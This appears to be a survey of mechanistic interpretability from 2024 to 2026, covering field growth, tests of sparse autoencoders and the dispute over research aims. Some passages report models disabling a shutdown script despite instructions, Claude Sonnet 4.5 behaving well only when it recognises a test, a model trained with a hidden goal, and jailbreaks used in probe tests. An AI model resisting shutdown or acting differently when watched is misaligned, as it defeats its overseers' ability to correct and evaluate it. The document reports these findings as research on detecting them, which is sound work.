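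Mechanistic interpretability had its first large expansion under that name in 2024 and 2025, and the older work it drew on had not declined. Work on image models is the main possible exception, because the Circuits thread ended in 2021 and its leading researchers turned to language models. But few people worked on image models to begin with, and nobody has published a yearly count of that work.

### Language models and sparse autoencoders

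Khanbayov and Kurban's counts can be used to roughly estimate how much of the growth came from language models. Papers with a keyword containing "language model" numbered fewer than 340 a year until 2022, then rose 3.9-fold from 944 in 2023 to 3,720 in 2025. At that rate, mechanistic interpretability would have grown to about 51 papers in 2025, but it reached 100. On this estimate, the boom in language models could account for about half of the 2025 total, and something else made interpretability grow faster than language model research. The comparison is loose because the language model count includes every keyword containing the phrase, while the mechanistic interpretability count covers a single keyword.

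There are good reasons to think the link is causal. Khanbayov and Kurban argue that pressure to understand models increases as people use them for more serious things, and they expect 300 to 500 papers a year on mechanistic interpretability by 2027. Their forecast should be treated with caution because it rests partly on a rule for spotting topics about to surge. Of the 71 topics they identified by applying the rule to 2022 data, only 19 went on to triple. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a more direct route, in which the success of models such as GPT-3 drew researchers from computer vision into language. Many researchers moved because vision had dominated the field, with papers at ICML 2020 over three times as likely to cite the main vision conference as any of the main language ones.

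Anthropic published its sparse autoencoder results on Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024, when four of the five conferences had already closed submissions for the year and NeurIPS was about to. Those results therefore explain almost none of the doubling of keyword papers from 13 to 27, though the smaller results from autumn 2023 may have contributed. Interpretability had also become the largest group of safety papers in 2023, before either set of results could have had much effect on accepted papers.

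The 100 papers of 2025, by contrast, all appeared late enough for the Sonnet results to have influenced them. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer model with inspiring "a flurry of followup work" and cite eleven examples from 2024. These citations are better evidence of influence than publication dates because they tie particular papers to the earlier study, but they don't show how many of those researchers would otherwise have done other interpretability work. Khanbayov and Kurban do not divide the 100 papers by method, which would be the next step in settling the question.

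### Tools, training and grants

Research on a language model's internals used to require a lot of private engineering. After leaving Anthropic's interpretability team to work independently, Neel Nanda became "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling", as he explains in the TransformerLens documentation. He wrote the library so that anyone could load a GPT-style model, save any internal activation, and edit or replace it while the model runs, as activation patching requires. The research listed on the project page includes Nanda and colleagues' study of modular addition. Later, Gemma Scope provided dictionaries, and Decode Research's website Neuronpedia let people look up features in a browser. Researchers readily used the released dictionaries but seldom built circuits from them, a gap that the circuit-tracer package was meant to fill in 2025.

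Free tools almost certainly increased the number of papers, because they cut the time between an idea and a result from weeks to hours for people without a laboratory's support. It is harder to say by how much. People also build tools for a field because it is already growing, so the timing alone doesn't show which caused the other.

Training programmes also brought people into the field. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe MATS, which has paired newcomers with experienced mentors since 2021, as a key point of entry for people from outside machine learning. ARENA, an online course, hosts the main introductory tutorial for TransformerLens. According to MATS, a participant in its summer 2024 programme co-founded an organisation called Decode Research. Students also seem to have wanted to work in the field. Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, remarked in 2024 that mechanistic interpretability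 was the topic that most excited researchers who had not yet started a doctorate.

Funding came largely from charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that these charities have granted millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability. Among all the safety papers in the conference classification, 120 credit Open Philanthropy, the largest of these funders, while 10 and 8 credit the next two.

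The same classification suggests that these institutions explain only part of the growth. A search of the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders found a connection in about 600. The share has fallen from 5 of 9 papers in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026. The search missed an estimated tenth of affiliations, and it covers all of AI safety, not just interpretability. Even so, most of the recent growth seems to come from researchers who had no funding from a safety charity or training from a safety programme. Some of them will have learned from the free tutorials, which don't appear in a paper's acknowledgements.

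### Laboratories, start-ups and Amodei's essay

Employment grew at roughly the same time as the papers. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) lists 70 organisations that have done technical work on AI safety, with an estimate of the staff at each. Ten of them have interpretability as their main subject, with about 122 people between them:

| Organisation | Founded | Estimated staff |
|---|---|---|
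| Anthropic | 2021 | 40 |
| David Bau's group | 2022 | 12 |
| Max Tegmark's group | 2022 | 5 |
| Timaeus | 2023 | 8 |
| Goodfire | 2024 | 29 |
| Transluce | 2024 | 15 |
| Tilde | 2024 | 5 |
| Guide Labs | 2024 | 4 |
| Decode Research | 2024 | 2 |
| Simplex | 2024 | 2 |

Six of the ten organisations began in 2024 and together employed 57 of the 122. The 122 is not comparable with Anthropic's earlier estimate of 50, so the two figures don't show that the field more than doubled in 17 months. The list gives each organisation only one category, so it counts Google DeepMind's researchers under general safety work. It also leaves out most academics who study interpretability without calling it safety. The compiler found the organisations with an AI search tool and checked their websites by hand. Readers pointed out that the list counts people at safety organisations and probably misses many who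 do similar work elsewhere.

The new companies help explain why the field grew because a start-up has to hire people, whereas a researcher can relabel an old project. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is another sign of how widely the work had spread by January 2025. The survey had contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, EleutherAI, Harvard, MIT and several other places.

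In April 2025 Dario Amodei made the most prominent public appeal for people to enter the field. He argued that interpretability was in a race with advances in AI. He thought researchers could develop a kind of MRI scan for AI, able to reliably find problems such as a tendency to deceive, within five to ten years, but that systems equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. His optimism about interpretability came mainly from the circuit-tracing results and from an exercise in which one team at Anthropic planted a flaw in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

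Amodei announced that Anthropic was "doubling down" on interpretability and aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. The company was also investing in interpretability start-ups. He urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to spend more on the research, and said competitors should invest in it if they did not want Anthropic to gain a commercial advantage. He said much of the work suits academics because it doesn't need huge computing resources. He asked governments to make companies disclose how they use interpretability to test models, but thought it was too early to require such tests. He also favoured limits on chip exports to China, which he hoped would give the research an extra year or two.

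Amodei's essay came too late to cause the growth up to 2025. ICLR, ICML, ACL and CVPR had all closed their 2025 submissions before it appeared, and the NeurIPS deadline followed within weeks, too soon for anyone to plan, run and write up much new research. Any effect would be on the workshop at the end of 2025, on hiring, and on papers from 2026. Amodei's company, Anthropic, was also competing for researchers, and his appeal to them ends by mentioning its vacancies.

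### Two communities meet

Some of the growth came from people who had been doing similar work for years. Language researchers held the first BlackboxNLP workshop on interpreting their models in 2018, and it soon became one of the most popular workshops at Association for Computational Linguistics conferences. Most people who called their work mechanistic came from outside that community, some from outside machine learning, and many were drawn by worries about AI safety. For some time, neither group paid much attention to the other. Newcomers saw little of the language researchers on the mechanistic group's forums, and many language researchers did not know those forums existed.

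When the newcomers began submitting to academic conferences in 2023, they often met with irritation. Yonatan Belinkov, one of the founders of BlackboxNLP, complained that one paper on reading and controlling models' internals had ignored a large body of work from the previous five years. Others objected that the newcomers kept reinventing probes. Belinkov still invited them to submit to his workshop, which held a panel on the divide that year.

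Language researchers then began to adopt the newcomers' label, "mechanistic interpretability". Saphra and Wiegreffe, who belong to the older community, think this was partly because the label attracted students and grants and showed that a researcher was taking part in the current discussion. They also credit the newcomers with the new popularity of interpretability as a whole. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka think the quarrel led both sides to re-examine their methods.

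The change of label makes the keyword count a poor measure of new research. In 2023, ACL and EMNLP accepted 160 papers on interpretability and analysis, while only 13 papers at the five conferences in Khanbayov and Kurban's data had the mechanistic keyword. By 2025 the keyword count had risen by 87, to 100. Relabelling just over half as many papers as ACL and EMNLP accepted in 2023 would be enough to produce that whole increase. Relabelling must explain less than that, because many of the 160 papers were studies of behaviour that nobody would call mechanistic, and EMNLP is not one of the five conferences. But no one has yet sorted the 100 papers from 2025 into new kinds of work and work that would previously have had a different label.

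By 2025 the two groups were at least publishing side by side. BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* list for that year includes CE-Bench, a test of how interpretable sparse autoencoder features are. A few years earlier, the BlackboxNLP community had complained that such work ignored it.

### Caution about 2026

Submissions to the workshop rose from 320 to 801 in seven months, after taking a year and a half to rise from 143 to 320. The organisers read hundreds of the 2026 abstracts, and often read one three times without understanding its claim. They then ran every submission and review from all three years through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text.

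The share of heavily flagged papers rose with each workshop. Single-author papers rose from 9 per cent of submissions in 2024 to 24 per cent, about 200 papers, in 2026. The share whose first author had more than one first-author submission rose from 6 to 19 per cent, and one person was first author on six. Both groups had more flagged text than average. The organisers rejected 59 submissions before review because their abstracts were incomprehensible or their references were badly fabricated.

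Pangram flags text based on writing style, so a flagged paper may still report careful experiments, perhaps by someone who writes English with difficulty. In practice, the flags did match reviewers' judgments of quality. Over 90 per cent of the papers the workshop highlighted had less than a quarter of their text flagged, and rejected papers had the most. Half of the reviews in 2026 also contained some flagged text, and 17 per cent were flagged throughout. Heavily flagged papers received an average score of 3.82 from AI-written reviews and 3.08 from human-written ones. On the 24 such papers that received both kinds, the AI-written reviews gave scores 1.38 points higher on average.

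The organisers did not try to estimate how much of the increase came from AI tools and how much from new researchers. As a crude adjustment, leaving out single-author papers reduces the 2024 total to about 130 and the 2026 total to about 610. That is still nearly a fivefold rise in two years, although co-authors can also use language models to write papers.

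## Tests of sparse autoencoders against simpler methods, 2024 to 2025

By early 2025 the largest laboratories had trained sparse autoencoders with millions of features. Researchers had evaluated them mostly by reading the features or by using scores such as reconstruction error. Neither approach shows whether sparse autoencoders are more useful for a practical task than simpler methods. Between late 2024 and spring 2025 several groups tested this directly, and the autoencoders usually did worse, although some of their shortcomings look fixable.

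### Detecting harmful requests

The simpler method was usually a linear probe, which learns one direction in a model's activations from labelled examples. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a comparison of linear probes and sparse autoencoders for recognising harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained on about 4,000 prompts. To make the task harder, they attached jailbreaks (text meant to trick a model into complying) to harmful requests and wrapped alarming text in innocent instructions, such as a request to count its words. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with different jailbreaks and wrappers.

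The team expected the autoencoders to do better on the new prompts, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features should have less room to learn spurious patterns in the training data than one that uses the whole activation. They measured the chance that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on the new ones. The best single feature did worse on both. About 20 features together could handle the familiar kinds but, contrary to the team's prediction, did distinctly worse on the new prompts.

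The autoencoder loses information, which explains part of the gap between it and the linear probe. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the real activations scored less than 0.002 lower on familiar kinds of prompt but 0.048 lower on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat transcripts closed about half of the gap, but the team couldn't explain the rest. Harmful intent may not break down into a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary of concepts would work poorly. Or the dictionary may lack the right concepts, which better training might fix.

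### Probing on 113 datasets

Because a single task could suit sparse autoencoders badly, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). Examples include determining whether a headline had made the front page and whether a sentence was grammatical. The researchers used activations from Gemma 2 9B and the Gemma Scope autoencoders.

With so many autoencoders available, one of them will beat the baseline on some dataset by luck. To guard against this, the team chose the method with the best validation score for each dataset, then reported its score on separate test data. They did this once with five standard methods and once with autoencoder probes added. Autoencoder probes had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding them slightly lowered the average test score.

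Autoencoders gave no meaningful advantage over simpler methods on average, even when the team made the training data poorer by cutting it to as few as two examples, making one answer much rarer than the other, or flipping up to half of the labels. They also did worse when the test prompts differed in kind from the training prompts. One feature could tell whether an English sentence contained the phrase "living room" with a score of 0.99, but it scored 0.64 on French translations because it doesn't fire on the French phrase. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet had responded in several languages, so features evidently vary a good deal in how far they generalise.

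Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes in October 2024, on a task about misuse of biology. Kantamneni and colleagues think a weak baseline may explain it. Anthropic's probes used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they copied Anthropic's approach, the share of datasets on which autoencoders did better than the baseline rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. They then improved the baseline in a comparable way, by adding a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, and the share fell to 8.7 per cent.

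### Steering and detection in AxBench

Probing tests only whether features can detect something. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) also tested whether features can change what a model writes. They took 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope features and had a language model write 144 training examples for each, half with the concept and half without. They compared about a dozen methods on two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

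The detection test used the same 0.5-to-1 scale as the probing studies. For steering, GPT-4o-mini graded each text from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a text that mentions the concept in every line but makes no sense scores zero.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
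| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen with the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Difference in means is close to the simpler method that mostly did worse than feature steering in Templeton and colleagues' comparison. That comparison used only one or two examples per concept. Given 72 examples with the concept and 72 without it, difference in means did better than autoencoder features. But autoencoder features steered better than linear probes, even though the probes were excellent detectors, so a direction that identifies a concept need not be one that produces it.

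The weak point of the test is its labels, which came from an automatic pipeline. A wrong label lowers the autoencoder's score even if the feature is good, and Wu and colleagues said that this partly explains the low scores. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They searched Gemma Scope for features whose activity matched a tag, kept the best 50 matches from each site, and chose a steering strength for each one. On tags from several of the sites, the features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but less well than prompting.

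This shows that many features do what a good label describes, but it is an easier test than AxBench. AxBench started from a concept and measured how well each method could produce it. Jørgensen and Hansen started from the features and kept the ones with a clear match, which excluded any concept without a good feature. The Stack Exchange tags are also simpler than AxBench's concepts, and prompting did better on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend feature steering for everyday use, because it works by damaging the model in a controlled way. They think it is more useful for checking what a feature means.

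### Different runs, different features

A dictionary could do poorly on these tasks and still be a true list of the model's features. If it is, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs that differed only in their random starting weights. Because the order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, they used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one dictionary with exactly one in the other, maximizing overall similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder directions and by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

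Two dictionaries of about 32,000 features for Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent of their features. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Features for percentage signs and for adverbs such as "often" appeared in both Pythia dictionaries. A feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations appeared in one but had no real counterpart in the other, although its explanation predicted its activity well. Across nine dictionaries, about 35 per cent of features still appeared in only one.

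Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less between runs than smaller ones. This is evidence against the explanation that a model has far more features than a dictionary can hold, so each run may find a different but genuine selection. Templeton and colleagues had good evidence that their dictionaries were missing many features, but if this explained the differences between runs, larger dictionaries should overlap more. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of what the model "truly" uses.

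The overlap between runs also depends on the training method. Autoencoders trained with the older ReLU and L1 penalty shared more features between runs than TopK autoencoders did, and earlier studies of small ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 had found over 90 per cent of features shared. Longer training increased the overlap. Another group improved TopK autoencoders by training two at once and pushing them towards the same features. Such overlap makes results easier to reproduce, but two runs can learn the same wrong features.

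### No correct dictionary size

Bricken and colleagues had seen features split as dictionaries grew, and it remained possible that a large enough dictionary would reach the basic units. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this on GPT-2 small in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* and found problems with both small and large dictionaries.

Small dictionaries leave out information that larger ones capture. The team took features from a dictionary of 1,536 and added them one at a time to a dictionary of 768. A feature that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that made it worse mostly duplicated something already there. The 657 features that resembled nothing in the smaller dictionary, including one for the phrase "make sure", tended to improve the reconstruction.

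Some features in large dictionaries combine several concepts, because the sparsity penalty favours one feature for a blue square over separate features for blue and for squares. To look for such compounds, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It broke the feature for Albert Einstein into parts that responded to scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of such parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

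The second autoencoder explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the first one's feature directions, so the simpler features it found don't fully account for the original ones. Leask and colleagues advised trying several dictionary sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. They were unsure whether basic units exist at all.

### Absorption

A compound feature can also damage the general feature that it overlaps. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found this in *A is for Absorption* when they looked for features that detect a word's first letter. One feature in a Gemma Scope dictionary for Gemma 2 2B fires on words that begin with S. In one of the team's examples, it fires on nearly all the S-words but not on "short", although the model can spell "short" correctly.

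The sparsity penalty explains why a "starts with S" feature can switch off on the word "short". Suppose "starts with S" is the direction (1, 0) and "short" is the direction (0, 1). An ordinary S-word has the activation (1, 0), and the word "short" has (1, 1) because it has both properties. If the dictionary has one feature for each direction, both are active at strength 1 on "short", so the L1 penalty is 2. If the "short" feature's direction is instead (0.71, 0.71), which already includes the S, that feature alone reconstructs "short" exactly at strength 1.41, and the penalty falls to 1.41. The "starts with S" feature must then be off on "short". An encoder row of (1, −1) achieves this, because it gives a score of 1 on an ordinary S-word and 0 on "short".

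Chanin and colleagues confirmed that this had happened in Gemma. The dictionary has a separate feature for the word "short". Its direction was about a fifth as aligned with the S direction as the main S feature's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied about as much "S". Deleting it did far more than deleting any other feature to stop the model from naming the letter. Deleting it had little effect when they first removed the S component from its direction.

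In feature absorption, a more specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general feature should detect. "A Is for Absorption" (2024) found this in every autoencoder it tested, several hundred in all, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not remove it. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a feature as a detector. A feature for deception could look correct on every example a researcher reads and still fail to activate on one kind of lie that a more specific feature has absorbed.

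Later training methods reduce absorption. Matryoshka autoencoders, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in December 2024, sort the dictionary into nested groups and require the smallest group to rebuild the activation on its own. A general feature in that group therefore can't rely on a more specific feature outside the group to cover some of its cases. Smith and colleagues, who were pessimistic about autoencoders overall, thought this modest change had made substantial progress on both absorption and compound features.

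### Why good scores can mislead

Absorption also shows a flaw in the usual way of comparing autoencoders, which scores them on reconstruction accuracy and sparsity. In the example above, the dictionary with the hole rebuilds the activation just as well with fewer features, so it scores better. Researchers had spent much of 2024 improving this trade-off.

SAEBench, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues published in 2025, scored more than 200 autoencoders on proxies like reconstruction loss and on more practical tests, such as whether features separate concepts or help a model unlearn something. Gains on the proxies did not reliably carry over to the practical tests. Matryoshka autoencoders, for example, did slightly worse on the proxies but much better at separating concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight kinds of autoencoder, from the original ReLU version to Matryoshka, and found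 that newer kinds did slightly better at probing, though the trend was not statistically significant. Two of them warned in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to the tasks people care about.

Automated interpretability scores have a different fault: they average over features. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case in which most of a dictionary's features each detect one pair of words and a few uninterpretable features account for all of the reconstruction, yet the average score would be excellent. They recommend giving more weight to features that fire often.

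*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that sparse autoencoders received similar scores on trained and random transformers. The paper's current title presents this as a fault of the metrics.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave each autoencoder feature a random direction and let training move it by no more than about 37 degrees. On Gemma 2 2B, these restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for ordinary ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with single features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's factual knowledge.

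These results are less damaging than they look, because the restricted directions are not really random. A limit of 37 degrees still lets training determine over a third of each direction's squared length. With the directions frozen completely, one kind of autoencoder explained 58 per cent of the variance instead of 85, and another scored about 0.6 on editing instead of 0.72 to 0.74. Learning the directions therefore matters on some metrics, but it made no difference on probing, where dictionaries with frozen and learned directions both scored 0.70. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, a few will line up with almost any concept by chance.

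Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known, as Conjecture had in 2022, but with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions instead of 512 in 256. Some features were much rarer than others, as they are in real text. Four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common. TopK recovered 43 per cent, and almost all of them when every feature was equally common. The artificial features were independent of one another, so these results do not settle how well TopK performs on a language model. On real models, it was less stable than ReLU from run to run.

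Two more papers from October 2026 reached similar conclusions. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* varied the amount of training data by up to a hundredfold and concluded that autoencoders can behave alike without containing the same features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports that features can pass the usual checks and still have several meanings or duplicate one another.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

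Probing and steering both start from a concept that someone has already named. A linear probe needs labelled examples of that concept, but an autoencoder doesn't. Peng, Movva and colleagues defend autoencoders on this basis in their 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. On this view, the negative results came from testing autoencoders on the kind of task where they are least useful.

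The studies with negative results contain some evidence that sparse autoencoders can expose flaws in datasets. While preparing their test, Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature for question marks separated the harmless prompts from the harmful ones. Only the harmless set contained questions, so any probe could have told the sets apart by detecting questions. They corrected the data before comparing the methods, so the autoencoder contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text but often disagreed with the labels of a standard grammar dataset. They had three language models relabel 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from about a quarter of the original labels. On the mislabelled sentences, the feature was more accurate than a linear probe trained on the faulty labels.

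But Kantamneni and colleagues then made the same kinds of discovery without an autoencoder. They ran an ordinary probe over a large body of text and read the passages on which it fired most strongly. They found, for example, that a probe for AI-written text was detecting punctuation at the end. It is easier to find something a second time, so the comparison slightly favours the simpler method. Autoencoders keep an advantage partly because they are convenient, since websites such as Neuronpedia already hold labels for their features, and partly because they split a pattern into several parts, while a probe gives only one direction.

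Anthropic tested discovery more directly in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). Four teams investigated the model with a hidden goal that Lindsey and colleagues later traced, without being told what the goal was. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the goal, relying on sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke the model into revealing itself. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and didn't find the goal. This is the best evidence that autoencoders can help find a problem nobody has described in advance. It doesn't show that they were necessary, because the successful teams could also search documents that stated the goal outright. An auditor may not have such documents for a model with a goal that nobody planted.

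Even supporters of the method accepted many of the criticisms. Sharkey, who had helped to introduce it, was first author of the survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which listed high reconstruction errors, the cost of training and the unproven assumption that features are linear as problems. The survey also noted that dictionaries may lack the concepts people need for practical work, and that a list of features in the activations doesn't explain the mechanism that computes them.

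In March 2025, Smith and colleagues' team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They wrote that their own probing result was disheartening but would not have persuaded them by itself. They were also swayed by the number of similar failures elsewhere, in probing, steering and unlearning, and by how few convincing successes there were. They argued that if autoencoders were a large step forward, it should not have been so hard to find tasks on which they beat simple methods. They had similar doubts about transcoders and crosscoders, on which circuit tracing depends, and suggested that the field had put too much into the whole family of methods.

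They still expected to use autoencoders to explore puzzling behaviour and faulty datasets, and they encouraged others to work on specific defects such as absorption instead of the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Their team turned to comparing versions of a model before and after further training, and to studying models that other researchers had deliberately made deceptive. This was an early step in the wider change of aims that the team announced in December.

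## The dispute over the field's aims, December 2025 to December 2026

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had stopped trying to fully reverse engineer neural networks. The team said its priority was to help the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) go well. It argued that partial understanding of models had already been useful for safety, while near-complete understanding still seemed far out of reach. It conceded that this goal was broader than mechanistic interpretability and said the label mattered little to it.

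### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Their leading example came from Anthropic's usual pre-release alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and when it recognised one it chose the most ethical action.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic looked for a way to make the model stop noticing. As Nanda described it in a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, they compared the model's activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" with those on prompts such as "you are talking to a real user". The difference gives a direction for evaluation awareness, which they subtracted while the model took the tests:

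$$x' = x - \alpha\,(h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{real}})$$

Here $x$ is the activation during the test, $h_{\text{test}}$ and $h_{\text{real}}$ are the activations on the two kinds of prompt, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. With the direction removed, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. The fix was partial, so this figure does not measure how the model treats real users, but it did show that the 0 per cent was wrong, which the tests alone could not have shown.

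Nanda concluded that the study had only recently become possible, because earlier models were not good enough at spotting tests. He also concluded that years of work towards complete understanding had contributed nothing to it, since the method was a subtraction. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the simple vector, although researchers had hoped that dictionaries would supply cleaner directions for this purpose.

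### Proxy tasks and simple methods

The DeepMind team recommends starting from a "North Star", a goal that matters for safety, such as making future models behave as though nobody is testing them. Researchers usually can't study the goal directly because those models don't exist yet. They therefore choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models and that should show whether they are getting closer to the goal. They try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop something more elaborate only if those fail.

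The team based its argument for proxy tasks on its experience with sparse autoencoders. It had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity, and Nanda said that he had learned little from the first half of that year. Nobody knew what it meant to reduce the error without eliminating it, or how low the error had to be. The team learned far more once it tested whether autoencoders beat probes on particular tasks. It concluded that autoencoders are good at suggesting hypotheses nobody had thought of, but that simpler methods work better when researchers already know which concept they are looking for.

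The team's example of trying simple methods first was an investigation of shutdown resistance. A model solving mathematics problems in a command-line environment was told that it would be shut down when it asked for the next problem. The model could disable the shutdown script, and models sometimes did so even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the written reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. They stopped there, without examining any activations. Reading a model's reasoning this way works only while the model writes down its reasons, a limitation that caused growing worry during 2026.

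Proxy tasks can mislead too. The team gave the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now", which would do very well on a benchmark but miss real deception. They also accepted curiosity-driven work, provided that researchers check every couple of weeks whether it is leading anywhere and eventually test their findings on an objective task. Lindsey's team, which had produced the leading example, worked more loosely, exploring a puzzling behaviour with whatever tools were available until they understood it. Lindsey found objective tasks useful mainly as a final check. The DeepMind team thought this approach suited Lindsey's unusually successful group better than it would suit most researchers.

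### The case for full reverse engineering

Critics replied that a field run this way would miss its most important discoveries. In a comment on the DeepMind post, one critic asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world, and considering only plans that would produce results within ten years. Another researcher answered that most progress comes from modest steps, and that such steps could substantially reduce the risks from AI without solving the whole problem. The DeepMind team accepted that undirected science might produce the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagreed about how much of it to do. They argued only that researchers already find such work so appealing that the next person choosing a project should probably favor more directed work.

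Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's work on sparse autoencoders for GPT-4, answered within days in a post called *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compared experiments on a model's behaviour to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. Each experiment rules out little, so a false assumption can last a long time. Full mechanistic understanding would be like opening the program in a debugger, where several false assumptions become visible at once. This matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as they would if a model were scheming and hiding it. Gao also argued that future systems will differ from today's, and that people who understand why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working.

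The two sides therefore disagree partly about timing. The DeepMind team assumed that AGI might arrive soon and that the first dangerous systems would resemble current language models. If both assumptions hold, a method that works on today's models is likely to be useful on those systems when they arrive. If AGI is decades away or works differently from current models, the case for basic science is much stronger. The two sides also disagree about feasibility. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, wrote that Nanda thought the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead, because he saw no way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

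The dispute also concerns incentives. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that research on a model's internals costs more than research on its outputs, yet the pragmatic view judges both by the same results. Work then survives if it beats the baseline, even if it explains nothing. The DeepMind team had partly anticipated this objection. It wrote that a proxy task can test understanding itself, and cited the exercise in which teams at Anthropic had to find a model's hidden goal.

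Many people kept pursuing the ambitious programme. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on it, and names Gao, Olah and Sharkey among them.

### Weight-sparse transformers and parameter decomposition

Gao and his colleagues at OpenAI had published their own attempt in November 2025, in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced nearly all of the weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few places, so it has few enough connections for a person to inspect. The method resembles Anthropic's 2022 attempt to train models with softmax linear units, but it restricts the connections instead of the activations.

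To find a circuit, the team chose a simple task with two possible answers and removed as much of the model as it could while keeping performance above a fixed level. The team replaced each removed part with its average activation. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One circuit, small enough for a person to check every step, determines whether a Python string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. An early MLP layer produces two signals, one for the presence of a quotation mark and one for its type. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it sets the prediction.

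However, weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, and the team had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They are far too weak to replace production models, so their value depends on whether researchers can use them to explain ordinary models.

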